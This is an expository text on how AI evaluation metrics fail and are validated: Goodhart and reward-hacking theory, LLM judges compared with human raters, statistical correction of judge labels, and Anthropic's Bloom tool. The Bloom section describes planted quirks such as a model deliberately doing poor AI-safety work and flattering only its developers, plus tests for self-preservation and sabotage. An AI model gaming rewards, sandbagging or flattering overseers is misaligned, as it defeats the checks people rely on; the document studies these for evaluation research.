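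Before that point, the correlation between the metric and the goal turns negative among the selected candidates. A bad scheme needs a larger discrepancy than a good one to pass the threshold, and under a power law larger discrepancies also tend to overshoot by more. The highest scorers are then worse on average than those that barely passed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from such cases. If the metric and the goal correlate at ρ overall, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half of all candidates. For 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for some distributions. In another of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the correlation turned negative only when about one in four million candidates was selected.

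The two papers seem to disagree about tail thickness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that thicker tails are worse, while Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner. Part of the difference arises because the discrepancy can depend on the goal. When it does, a thinner tail means that a discrepancy of a given size is likely only if the goal is even lower, so a high score is stronger evidence of a bad scheme.

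The rest comes from comparing tails at the same threshold. At a threshold of 54, a tail with b = 2.5 lets through about one scheme in 400 and a tail with b = 3 about one in 2,900, so the search with b = 3 is much more selective. Majka and El-Mhamdi also derive the share of cases above the threshold. For high thresholds it is (η/m)^(b−1), the same expression as for the average goal. The top one in 400 therefore has an average goal of about 1/400 with either tail. If two searches are equally selective, tail thickness does not affect the average goal in this example, so the example gives no reason to prefer metrics with thick-tailed errors.

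Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more general classification for best-of-N selection, in which a language model produces N answers and a scoring model picks one. They assume that the goal has an upper limit and that the discrepancy between the score and the goal is independent of the goal. If the discrepancies are normal, the expected goal keeps rising towards its limit as N grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, the expected goal levels off. If their tails are heavy, it eventually returns to the average. The overall correlation between score and goal does not change which of these happens, but a higher correlation delays the decline in the heavy-tailed case.

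Even normally distributed discrepancies can be harmful if they are not independent of the goal. If the scores of bad answers vary more than those of good ones, the most extreme scores will eventually come from bad answers, and Gui and colleagues prove that selection can then do worse than a random choice. The reassuring result for jointly normal variables does not apply here, because it requires the same spread at every level of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the expected goal falls without limit. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, and only the thickness of its tail varies, so an audit for bias and typical error size would not detect the problem.

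### Interventions, omitted goals and hackable metrics

The model M = G + ξ assumes that the search picks among options without altering them. The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish include cases that this assumption leaves out. Two of the four, the regressional and extremal variants, require only selection. The regressional variant is the normal case above, where selecting for the metric also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the relationship between metric and goal differs from the one people observed. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings predict damage well only in ordinary weather.

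The causal variant requires an intervention. A company that uses a model of wind speeds to place its turbines may find that the turbines slow the wind. Filling potholes to reduce hard braking was a failure of this kind. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate each variant with a simple model but prove no theorems about them, so their categories help people recognise a risk but not measure it.

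*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies metrics that omit part of the goal. Its example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of these four values, whose squares can total at most 100 because users' attention is limited. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the metric, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. An automatically chosen metric is likely to have the same gap if a model builds it from whatever data are available.

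Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts towards the first two, the total rises until all four values reach 5, where it is 20. The total then falls, but the metric, which counts only revenue and engagement, continues to rise. It peaks at 14.1, up from 2 at the start, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two have fallen to zero. The total is then also 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

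Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, everything missing from the metric ends at its lowest possible value. If that value is low enough, the loss can exceed any bound. The key assumptions are that the attributes compete for a limited resource and that the gain from increasing any one of them is eventually outweighed by the resulting loss in the others. If maintaining diversity and well-being had used none of that resource, the optimiser would have gained nothing by reducing them.

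The paper also examines two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the metric is a real gain. The other is to revise the metric as conditions change, for example by adding diversity to the metric once it has become scarce. Both require knowing what the metric omits. The second also requires an optimiser that does not waste resources and people who react faster than it changes conditions.

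In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for metrics that are safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a metric unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the metric while lowering the goal. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A metric that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

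That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else scores 0.6 on the second metric. One that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.5, although it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. Because probabilities can change by small amounts, a robot can raise its score slightly while doing much less of the work that the metric omits.

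Skalse and colleagues prove this for standard models of sequential decisions with finitely many states and actions. If the available behaviours include every small random variation on some behaviour, a metric is unhackable only if it ranks all the available behaviours exactly as the goal does, or if the metric or the goal gives them all the same value. If there are only finitely many behaviours, other unhackable metrics exist, provided that the behaviours differ in more than one dimension. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this last condition to the original theorem.

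The definition is very demanding because a single pair of behaviours in the wrong order makes a metric hackable, even if no optimiser would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable metric is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls it too restrictive because a metric passes only if it is equivalent to the goal up to scaling. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible behaviour, but it gives no probability of failure.

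### Checking the assumptions

These results depend on how the discrepancy between the metric and the goal behaves, and observing that discrepancy requires observing the goal. A trusted reference can stand in for the goal, but any error it shares with the metric cancels out when the two are compared.

The tail would be hard to measure even with a perfect reference. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to a small top share of scores can change the expected result of a best-of-N search by at most N times that share, as a fraction of the goal's range. If the fault affects only the top one in 100,000 scores, it changes the expected best of 100 by at most 0.1% of the range, which is too little for an ordinary test to detect. A search through 100,000 options could select an option with a faulty score, so good results in a small search do not guarantee good results in a larger one.

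Few researchers have measured such tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined reward models, which score a language model's outputs and are usually trained on human judgements. They used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. This is mildly reassuring, but it describes M rather than ξ. Kwa and colleagues also say the goal and the error are probably not independent, although several of their proofs assume they are.

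Gui and colleagues avoided the first problem by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures in the tail were rare and all occurred in code generation. But each question had only 32 candidate answers, so the test covered small searches. Safety outcomes are also much harder to check than a program or a maths answer.

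Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged and returns an answer it could already have produced. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a limit on how far selection can shift the distribution of answers, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the best of n answers, the divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. Training changes the model itself and has no such built-in limit, so developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the score.

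If the scores have a heavy tail, that penalty may not help. Kwa and colleagues prove that some models then have an arbitrarily high average score and an almost negligible divergence from the original model, yet do no better on the goal. For example, a model could give an output that scores above a million once in every 100,000 answers and otherwise behave almost exactly like the original. These rare outputs add at least 10 to the average score, and they can be even rarer if higher scores are available. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model, and Kwa and colleagues think a different result is more likely under the usual penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. A theorem about selection can therefore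 understate the risk in training. Experiments find that training scores and reference scores diverge, but these theorems do not predict when.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from this kind of mathematics that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The bound from Gui and colleagues supports that premise for searches larger than any yet tested. Maier and colleagues also stress that training never fully maximises its stated objective. This adds another source of discrepancy, but it also keeps real systems short of the limit in which the strong form appears. They further claim that the strong form is plausibly the default. This goes beyond the theorems, which identify the discrepancies that would produce the strong form but not how common those discrepancies are.

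## Comparisons with human ratings and survey answers

The trusted reference for a metric usually comes from people. Researchers have human raters score the same outputs as the metric, or ask survey respondents about their own lives, and then calculate how closely the metric agrees with those ratings or answers. This is the most direct test of criterion validity. Many evaluators skip it, even though a rough version needs only a few people and 50 to 100 examples.

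### How often evaluators check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which they found by screening 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure appeared in 53.4% of the papers. This count was lenient, since it included papers that offered only an argument that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

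Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching with a known answer, while 17.1% used LLM judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching leaves little room for judging errors, but few safety questions have a known answer. Safety is also more vaguely defined. Of the papers that defined their subject, 47.8% used a contested definition, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example.

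LLM judges have since become much more common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract details from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 about generating text. Of the text-generation papers published before 2023, fewer than 1% used LLM judges. In 2025, 46% did, and 43% used human evaluation. The counts for the whole period were as follows:

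| Papers on text generation | Number |
|---|---|
| All papers analysed | 3,334 |
| Used an LLM judge | 679 |
| Used both an LLM judge and human raters | 433 |
| Compared the judge with the raters | 254 |

Of the papers that used an LLM judge, 37% checked it against human ratings. Another 179 papers used both an LLM judge and human ratings but reported no comparison. In about three quarters of these, the judge and people scored at least one of the same criteria, so the data for a comparison already existed.

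When authors compared the judges with human raters, the two agreed moderately well about overall quality but much less well about specific qualities. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues coded by hand, the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, with a wide spread. If authors are more willing to publish high correlations than low ones, typical agreement is even lower.

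### AutoMetrics

The judges in these papers mostly apply criteria written by a person. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also chooses the criteria. It combines rubrics written by a language model with selection by correlation and fitted weights, and is meant for tasks with fewer than 100 human ratings.

The system first generates candidate metrics. A language model writes ten single criteria and five longer rubrics for the task, and the system builds two more judges, one from rated examples and one by optimising a prompt. For product descriptions, the criteria included an active and positive tone, keywords for search engines, and the absence of links and generic phrases.

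In the second step, the system retrieves existing metrics from a bank of 48 drawn from earlier research. Each has a card that documents its purpose and limits. A search model and a language model compare these cards, and those of the generated criteria, with a description of the task and keep 30 candidates.

The third step is to weight the candidates by partial least squares, a form of regression that can handle more predictors than examples. Let X be a table with one row for each rated output and one column for each candidate's standardised scores, and let y be the human ratings. The method finds the weights w, with squares that add up to 1, that maximise

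cov(Xw, y)².

The system looks for the weighted sum of the candidate metrics that varies most closely with the ratings. It keeps the five candidates with the largest weights and repeats the fit on those five. If a criterion written by a language model ends up with a negative weight, the system also drops it, because scores on such a criterion should rise with quality.

The last step is a report for the user, with the chosen metrics, their weights and their correlation with the ratings.

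Ryan and colleagues tested the system on five tasks, using either GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-32B as the judge. They measured agreement between the metric and people with Kendall's τ, which is the share of output pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance.

| Task | Best existing metric | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
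|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that the metric orders as people did is (1 + τ)/2. The best result in the table, 0.382, therefore corresponds to about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The results for code suggestions correspond to 57% or 58%. The figure for travel plans with GPT-4o-mini is 48%, which is no better than chance.

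Ties matter most for product descriptions, which people rated only with a thumb up or down. If the ratings were evenly split, half of all pairs would be ties. Under the usual correction for ties, a perfect metric with no ties of its own could then reach a correlation of only about 0.71, and a correlation of 0.382 would mean the metric agreed with people on 77% of the pairs they rated differently.

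The main claim is that AutoMetrics correlates with human ratings up to 33.4% better than a plain LLM judge, a gain reported for product descriptions. The table does not clearly support this number. It shows gains on that task of 40% with Qwen and 107% with GPT-4o-mini, and a larger gain on code suggestions with Qwen, where the correlation rises almost sixfold, from 0.025 to 0.145. The 33.4% may come from AutoMetrics' own correlation on product descriptions, which is 0.334. Percentage gains are misleading here because even a small improvement on a correlation near zero produces a large percentage. With Qwen, the share of pairs ranked in the same order as the human ratings rises from 64% to 69% on product descriptions and from 51% to 57% on code suggestions.

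Ryan and colleagues' claim that AutoMetrics beats every alternative on all five tasks holds with Qwen but not with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, it clearly lost on travel plans and was level with the best existing metric on chatbot helpfulness.

The results for travel plans are also imprecise. The published margins of error cover five runs, apparently on the same test outputs, since the best existing metric shows no variation between runs. They therefore don't account for which outputs happened to be in the test. Training used 37 of the 72 travel plans, which left at most 35 for testing. With 35 plans, chance alone typically moves τ by about 0.12. The result of 0.365 is probably not due to chance, but the true value could be much lower or higher.

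### Selection by chance

The small training set is a more serious problem. In the fit described above, each candidate's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings, so keeping the candidates with the largest weights means keeping those that correlate most strongly. The council picked one of its 500 street measurements in the same way.

Suppose there are 37 rated travel plans and 30 candidate metrics that are unrelated to quality and to one another. Each metric's correlation with the ratings has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√36, or 0.17. The largest of the 30 correlations, ignoring sign, will be about 0.37 on average. Combining the five strongest metrics with AutoMetrics' weights would give a correlation of almost 0.6 on the 37 plans and zero on new ones. With 80 examples, the largest single correlation due to chance would still be about 0.26.

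Real candidates overlap and some of them are good, so luck plays a smaller part than in this calculation. Chance selection has not inflated the correlations in the table, because they come from outputs that the system had not used for fitting. Instead, it fills the metric with useless components, which lowers its performance on new outputs. This may explain the failure on travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, although Qwen did well with a training set of the same size. A comparison method that fits a regression to existing metrics alone had negative correlations on the two tasks with the least data, −0.214 for product descriptions and −0.119 for travel plans.

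Ryan and colleagues warn about spurious correlations when there are many candidate metrics and few examples. In their development tests on travel plans, the system did better with generated criteria alone (0.433) than when it could also choose existing metrics (0.329). They suspect that existing metrics are noisier on unfamiliar tasks and more likely to be chosen by chance. The system therefore uses only generated criteria by default if the user supplies fewer than 80 examples. They advise users to have experts remove criteria that make no sense. They also found that a metric built with one language model performs worse when another model runs it.

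The report for users includes a warning if the correlation with human ratings is not significant at the 5% level. Such a check helps only if it uses fresh examples. On 37 examples, a correlation of 0.33 is enough for significance, and at least one of 30 unrelated candidates will reach it 79% of the time. (Two further experiments, on deliberately worsened outputs and on using the metrics to improve an airline agent, provide other kinds of evidence.)

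### Expert rubrics and machine-made ones

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, tested whether a model could improve a rubric written by experts. It used four sets of responses that people had scored. One set consisted of school essays and two involved biology. The fourth, HarmBench, contains responses to requests for harmful material, such as help with cybercrime. Three people had judged whether each of these responses complied with the request, which gave it a score from 0 to 3.

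The simplest method was to give a language model the original rubric and ask for a score. In a second method, a model first rewrote the rubric with more detailed rules and examples. In a third, a model split the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm then fitted their weights to 85 synthetic examples. In a fourth, software optimised the wording of the prompt, again using synthetic examples. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the scoring scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

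| Responses | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric | Weighted criteria | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | not tested | 0.122 |
| DNA-ordering tasks | 0.038 | 0.133 | not tested | 0.188 |

The original rubric was best or nearly best everywhere, and the difference was largest on the safety task. A judge that gave every HarmBench response the middle score of 1.5 would have an average error of at most 0.5. With the rewritten rubric, the five models tested had errors between 0.436 and 0.524, so at least one did worse than a judge that always gave 1.5.

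The optimised prompt was less consistently bad. On HarmBench it worked about as well as the original rubric with GPT-4.1 mini (0.116 against 0.114), but it failed with GPT-4.1. On the DNA-ordering tasks, four different models had the same error, 0.188, with optimised prompts, which suggests the prompts made them all give the same scores. Dev and colleagues think the optimisation fitted peculiarities of the synthetic examples. That would be the chance-selection problem again, with the added difficulty that the examples were not real responses.

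The comparison favours the original rubric in one respect, because the experts used it to produce the reference scores for the essays and the biology answers. A rewritten rubric that captured good writing better than the experts' version would have appeared less accurate. The safety result is harder to explain this way, because the raters only had to decide whether a response complied.

Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which three non-experts graded the essays and three graded the biology answers. On the essays, the error of GPT-4.1 with the original rubric was about 3 percentage points lower than that of the non-experts. On the biology answers, the difference was not significant after allowing for differences between individual graders. Three people per task are too few to represent non-experts in general. The cost difference is less doubtful, since the model was more than a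 thousand times cheaper.

### Estimating life satisfaction

For some constructs, including life satisfaction, which some governments want to use in policy, a person's own answer is a better reference than an outsider's rating. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could estimate life satisfaction from other facts about a person. The study took 64,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries, and turned each person's age, income, health, employment, country and other answers into a short profile. Four models then estimated each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody told the models how much weight to give to income or health, so each model in effect chose its own weights.

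The average error was 1.57 points for the best two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, and 1.80 for the worst, Gemma 3. An ordinary regression on the same facts had an error of 1.37. The comparison favored the regression, which was fitted to four fifths of the survey, while the models had no such training. Still, the regression's error was 0.43 points lower than Gemma's, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare a shift of 0.4 points to the effect of losing a job or getting married.

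The models' implicit weights were systematically too low for income and how free people felt, and too high for unemployment, poor health and the importance people attached to democracy. All except Claude 3.5 Haiku also predicted that satisfaction rises strongly with education, although the survey shows little such link after controlling for income and other circumstances. This is probably because people write about education as a route to a good life more often than the data justify.

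The models missed most of the differences between countries. After adjustment for individual circumstances, the survey's country scores ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models mostly put them between 0.5 below and 0.5 above, and Llama put them within 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models gave these countries an effect near zero or below it. They also rated Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest adjusted scores, only slightly worse than average. An average error of 1.57 might be acceptable for a rough guess about one person, but a development agency that ranked countries by these estimates would be badly misled.

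Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, where surveys are scarcest and an automatic estimate would be most useful. Within countries, errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or less, the group that policymakers concerned with well-being would presumably most want to find.

One experiment suggests how such errors arise. The researchers gave the models fabricated papers reporting that, for example, people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less so. They then asked the models about people with traits that the papers did not mention but that were worded somewhere between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. In three of the four models, the estimates changed smoothly with the similarity of the wording, while Claude's changed very little.

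The researchers also tried to correct Claude's estimates by telling it that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Its estimates for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved towards the survey answers but remained too high. Estimates for Latin American countries also changed, although the added sentence didn't mention them. The effects of adding facts to the prompt are therefore hard to control, and survey data are needed to check whether the correction has worked.

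### Is agreement with raters enough?

Survey respondents know best how satisfied they are, but raters can be wrong about whether a summary is accurate or an AI system is safe. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that a metric's correlation with human ratings is only convergent evidence, which is weak if the ratings themselves are invalid. Researchers often define rating criteria vaguely, and raters interpret them differently.

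The critique gives an example from SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings that many studies use to validate LLM judges. The original raters scored fluency by comparing five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, and their instructions defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences. Of three later studies that tested LLM judges on these ratings, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another wrote its own. The third used the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Their scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. The judges' scores could correlate with the ratings for a reason other than fluency, such as raters and judges both liking polished writing.

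Agreement among the judges themselves is even weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators on analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33), so the judges mostly agreed about something other than what the humans saw.

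Disagreement among the human raters also limits how high such a correlation can be, which explains part of its weakness. If k raters agree at r, their average score has a reliability of about kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), or 0.23 for three raters at 0.09. A judge's correlation with that average can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, so even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.48.

Researchers sometimes set this ceiling too low. An average contains less noise than a single rating, so a judge can correlate more strongly with the average of several raters than the raters do with each other. If any two raters correlate at 0.3, a judge that captured exactly what they have in common would correlate at 0.75 with the average of three. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) nevertheless treats the agreement between individual raters as the practical limit for a judge. It compared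 its judge with the average of three raters and found correlations from 0.156 to 0.575, depending on the task.

The same mistake can make an LLM judge look better than it is. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an LLM judge correlated more closely with the average of 16 experts than single experts did with one another. But if the experts correlate with one another at 0.3, a seventeenth expert would correlate at about 0.51 with the average of the other 16, so a judge would have to exceed 0.51, not 0.3, to do better than another expert.

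Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare models with human annotators fairly, and their test is the best reply to the critique. They leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. The model wins against a person if it does significantly better, after an allowance for its lower cost, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples, and it doesn't require anyone to be right all the time. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting.

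*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to data in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.6, agreement in the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. The 18 models tested on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, though choosing the best of five makes a pass by chance more likely.

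These tests address only part of the critique. A model that passes can replace one annotator, but the tests assume that the annotators' ratings are valid. If all the annotators mistake confident answers for truthful ones, a model that makes the same mistake will pass. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which would exclude the legal scores for comprehensiveness. They also note that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. A pass is strong evidence for a task such as labelling an article's topic, where the only aim is to replace an annotator. It is weaker evidence for safety, because raters can read a transcript but cannot observe whether the system would cause harm later.

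### Correcting a metric with a sample of true labels

A judge that fails such a test may still be useful if its errors can be measured. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference to remove the judge's bias, combining the judge's labels for every item with human labels for a random sample.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot misleads users. An LLM judge reads 10,000 conversations and flags 30% of them. People then check 200 of these conversations, chosen at random. In this sample the judge flagged 56 (28%), while people found 44 to be misleading (22%). The judge's figure is therefore too high by 6 percentage points in the sample, and the corrected estimate for all the conversations is

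0.30 − (0.28 − 0.22) = 0.24.

The human figure of 22% is also a valid estimate, but the judge flagged a smaller share of conversations in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few misleading ones. The correction accounts for this.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the general formula as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ),

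where p̂ is the share that the judge flags among all the items, m is the number of checked items, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's label and the human label for item j, with 1 for misleading and 0 for not. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. In a random sample, the judge's average error equals its average error overall, apart from chance, so subtracting it leaves the true share.

The quality of the judge affects only the precision of the estimate. The variance is roughly p(1 − p)/n + Var(Ŷ − Y)/m, where p is the share of items the judge flags, n is the number it labels, m is the number people label, and Ŷ and Y are the judge's and the human labels. Suppose that 40 of the 44 misleading conversations in the sample were among the 56 that the judge flagged. The margin of error is then about ±4.4 percentage points, compared with ±5.7 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, people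 would have to check about 340 conversations to reach the same precision. If the judge had flagged conversations at random, the corrected estimate would have been less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A later version, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, which is estimated from the data and falls towards 0 if the judge adds nothing. This version still needs enough labels to estimate the weight, and the accompanying software does not report results with fewer than 15.

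The conversations that people check must be sampled at random. If the company in the example checked only those the judge had flagged, people would confirm 40 out of 56, or 71%, and the judge's apparent error would be 29 percentage points. Subtracting that from 30% would give a rate of about 1%, which is wrong because the formula would apply an error found only among flagged conversations to all 10,000. Even if the company applied the error only to the flagged conversations, the estimate would leave out the misleading ones that the judge did not flag.

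A company can check a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the others if it knows each conversation's chance of being chosen. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses these chances to weight the errors. If people check half of the flagged conversations and a twentieth of the others, each error found in a flagged conversation counts twice and each error found in the others counts 20 times. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes it as a method for studies that use machine labels as variables in a regression, where errors can distort the relationships between variables as well as the averages.

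A single correction to the life-satisfaction estimates for all 64 countries would fix the worldwide average but leave the differences between countries too small, because the models' estimates were too high in Ethiopia and too low in Mexico. An agency comparing countries would need a random sample of real answers from each one. The sample could be smaller than 1,000 people per country if the models' errors varied less from person to person than satisfaction itself does.

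Both methods treat the human checkers' labels as true, so they remove the judge's bias but not the checkers'. They also correct only overall statistics, such as averages and regression coefficients, so the company in the example still doesn't know which unchecked conversations the judge got wrong. A new version of the chatbot might mislead users in ways that the judge handles differently, so the company would need to check a new sample.

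The ordinary margins of error also assume that the company fixes the number of checks in advance. If it keeps checking until the rate looks acceptable, the true rate will lie outside the stated margin more often than it should. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid when checking stops this way. A second LLM judge would not be a reliable substitute for the human checker, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

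## Tests on planted differences and changed conditions

A comparison with human ratings is only as reliable as the raters. Testers can avoid this problem by creating cases that they know differ in the construct and checking whether the metric separates them. They then change something irrelevant and check whether the score stays the same. For instance, the council could edit the zebra crossing out of a street photograph and have its LLM judge score both versions. The version without the crossing should score as more dangerous. If the council changes only the colour of a parked car, the score should stay the same.

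Testing a metric on planted differences is attractive for AI safety because nobody knows how often a given model flatters its users or sabotages its work. Testers can't compare the metric with the true rate, but they can check that it gives a higher score to a model they have made misbehave.

### How Bloom works

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures how often a language model shows a particular behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published it on its alignment research blog in December 2025. A researcher describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. Language models then carry out the measurement in four stages.

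1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of what the behaviour is and how it arises.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Each includes a setting, a simulated user and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions for the model under test.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and any software tools, and converses with the model under test until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
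4. **Judgment.** An LLM judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more. A person chooses the behaviour to test, but models choose the situations and questions and assign the scores. In the tool's current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model also writes the 1-to-10 rubric. Automation makes testing very fast. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to produce benchmarks for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, which they ran on 16 models.

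### Ten planted quirks

To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues chose ten quirks, such as becoming more excitable as a conversation goes on, defending the dignity of inanimate objects and doing deliberately poor work on AI safety research. For each quirk, they used a system prompt to instruct a Claude model to show it. They ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instruction, and did this three times. They hid the instruction from the models that ran and scored the conversations. The instructed model had a clearly higher elicitation rate for nine of the ten quirks, whether or not Bloom had example transcripts to work from.

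The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. If they are right, the metric worked, and the instruction failed to create a difference for it to detect. But a judge that mistook every confident answer for self-promotion would have produced the same scores. Only reading the transcripts can distinguish these explanations, and the tool's own developers did the reading here.

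The test was also easier than it may appear, because Bloom looked for the behaviour using the same description that the model was instructed to follow. Suppose the description of flattery mentions praise but not withholding criticism. The instructed model will praise people, the judge will look for praise, and the metric will separate the two models perfectly, even though it misses part of what people mean by flattery. The test therefore shows that Bloom can recognise a model acting out a description, but not that the description is good.

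Separation also does not show that the rate is right. One quirk, "contextual optimism", is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. In one set of runs, the model with this instruction scored 7 or more only 24% of the time and 3 or less 60% of the time, perhaps because many of the scenarios did not trigger the quirk. A developer who saw a rate of 24% in a new model might suspect a mild tendency rather than a standing instruction.

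Small differences are harder to detect than planted ones. With rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 20 percentage points with 50 runs per model and about 11 with 150. The nine successes are good evidence that Bloom can tell a model with a strong quirk from one without it, but they don't show that it can rank two ordinary models whose rates differ by five points.

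Gupta and colleagues made one comparison using natural differences between models. Anthropic had already measured how far four Claude models favour themselves when they act as judges, and Bloom ranked the four in the same order. Two random rankings of four models would agree one time in 24. However, the researchers gave Bloom example transcripts modelled on the earlier test, so the two measurements were not independent.

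### Forty hand-labelled transcripts

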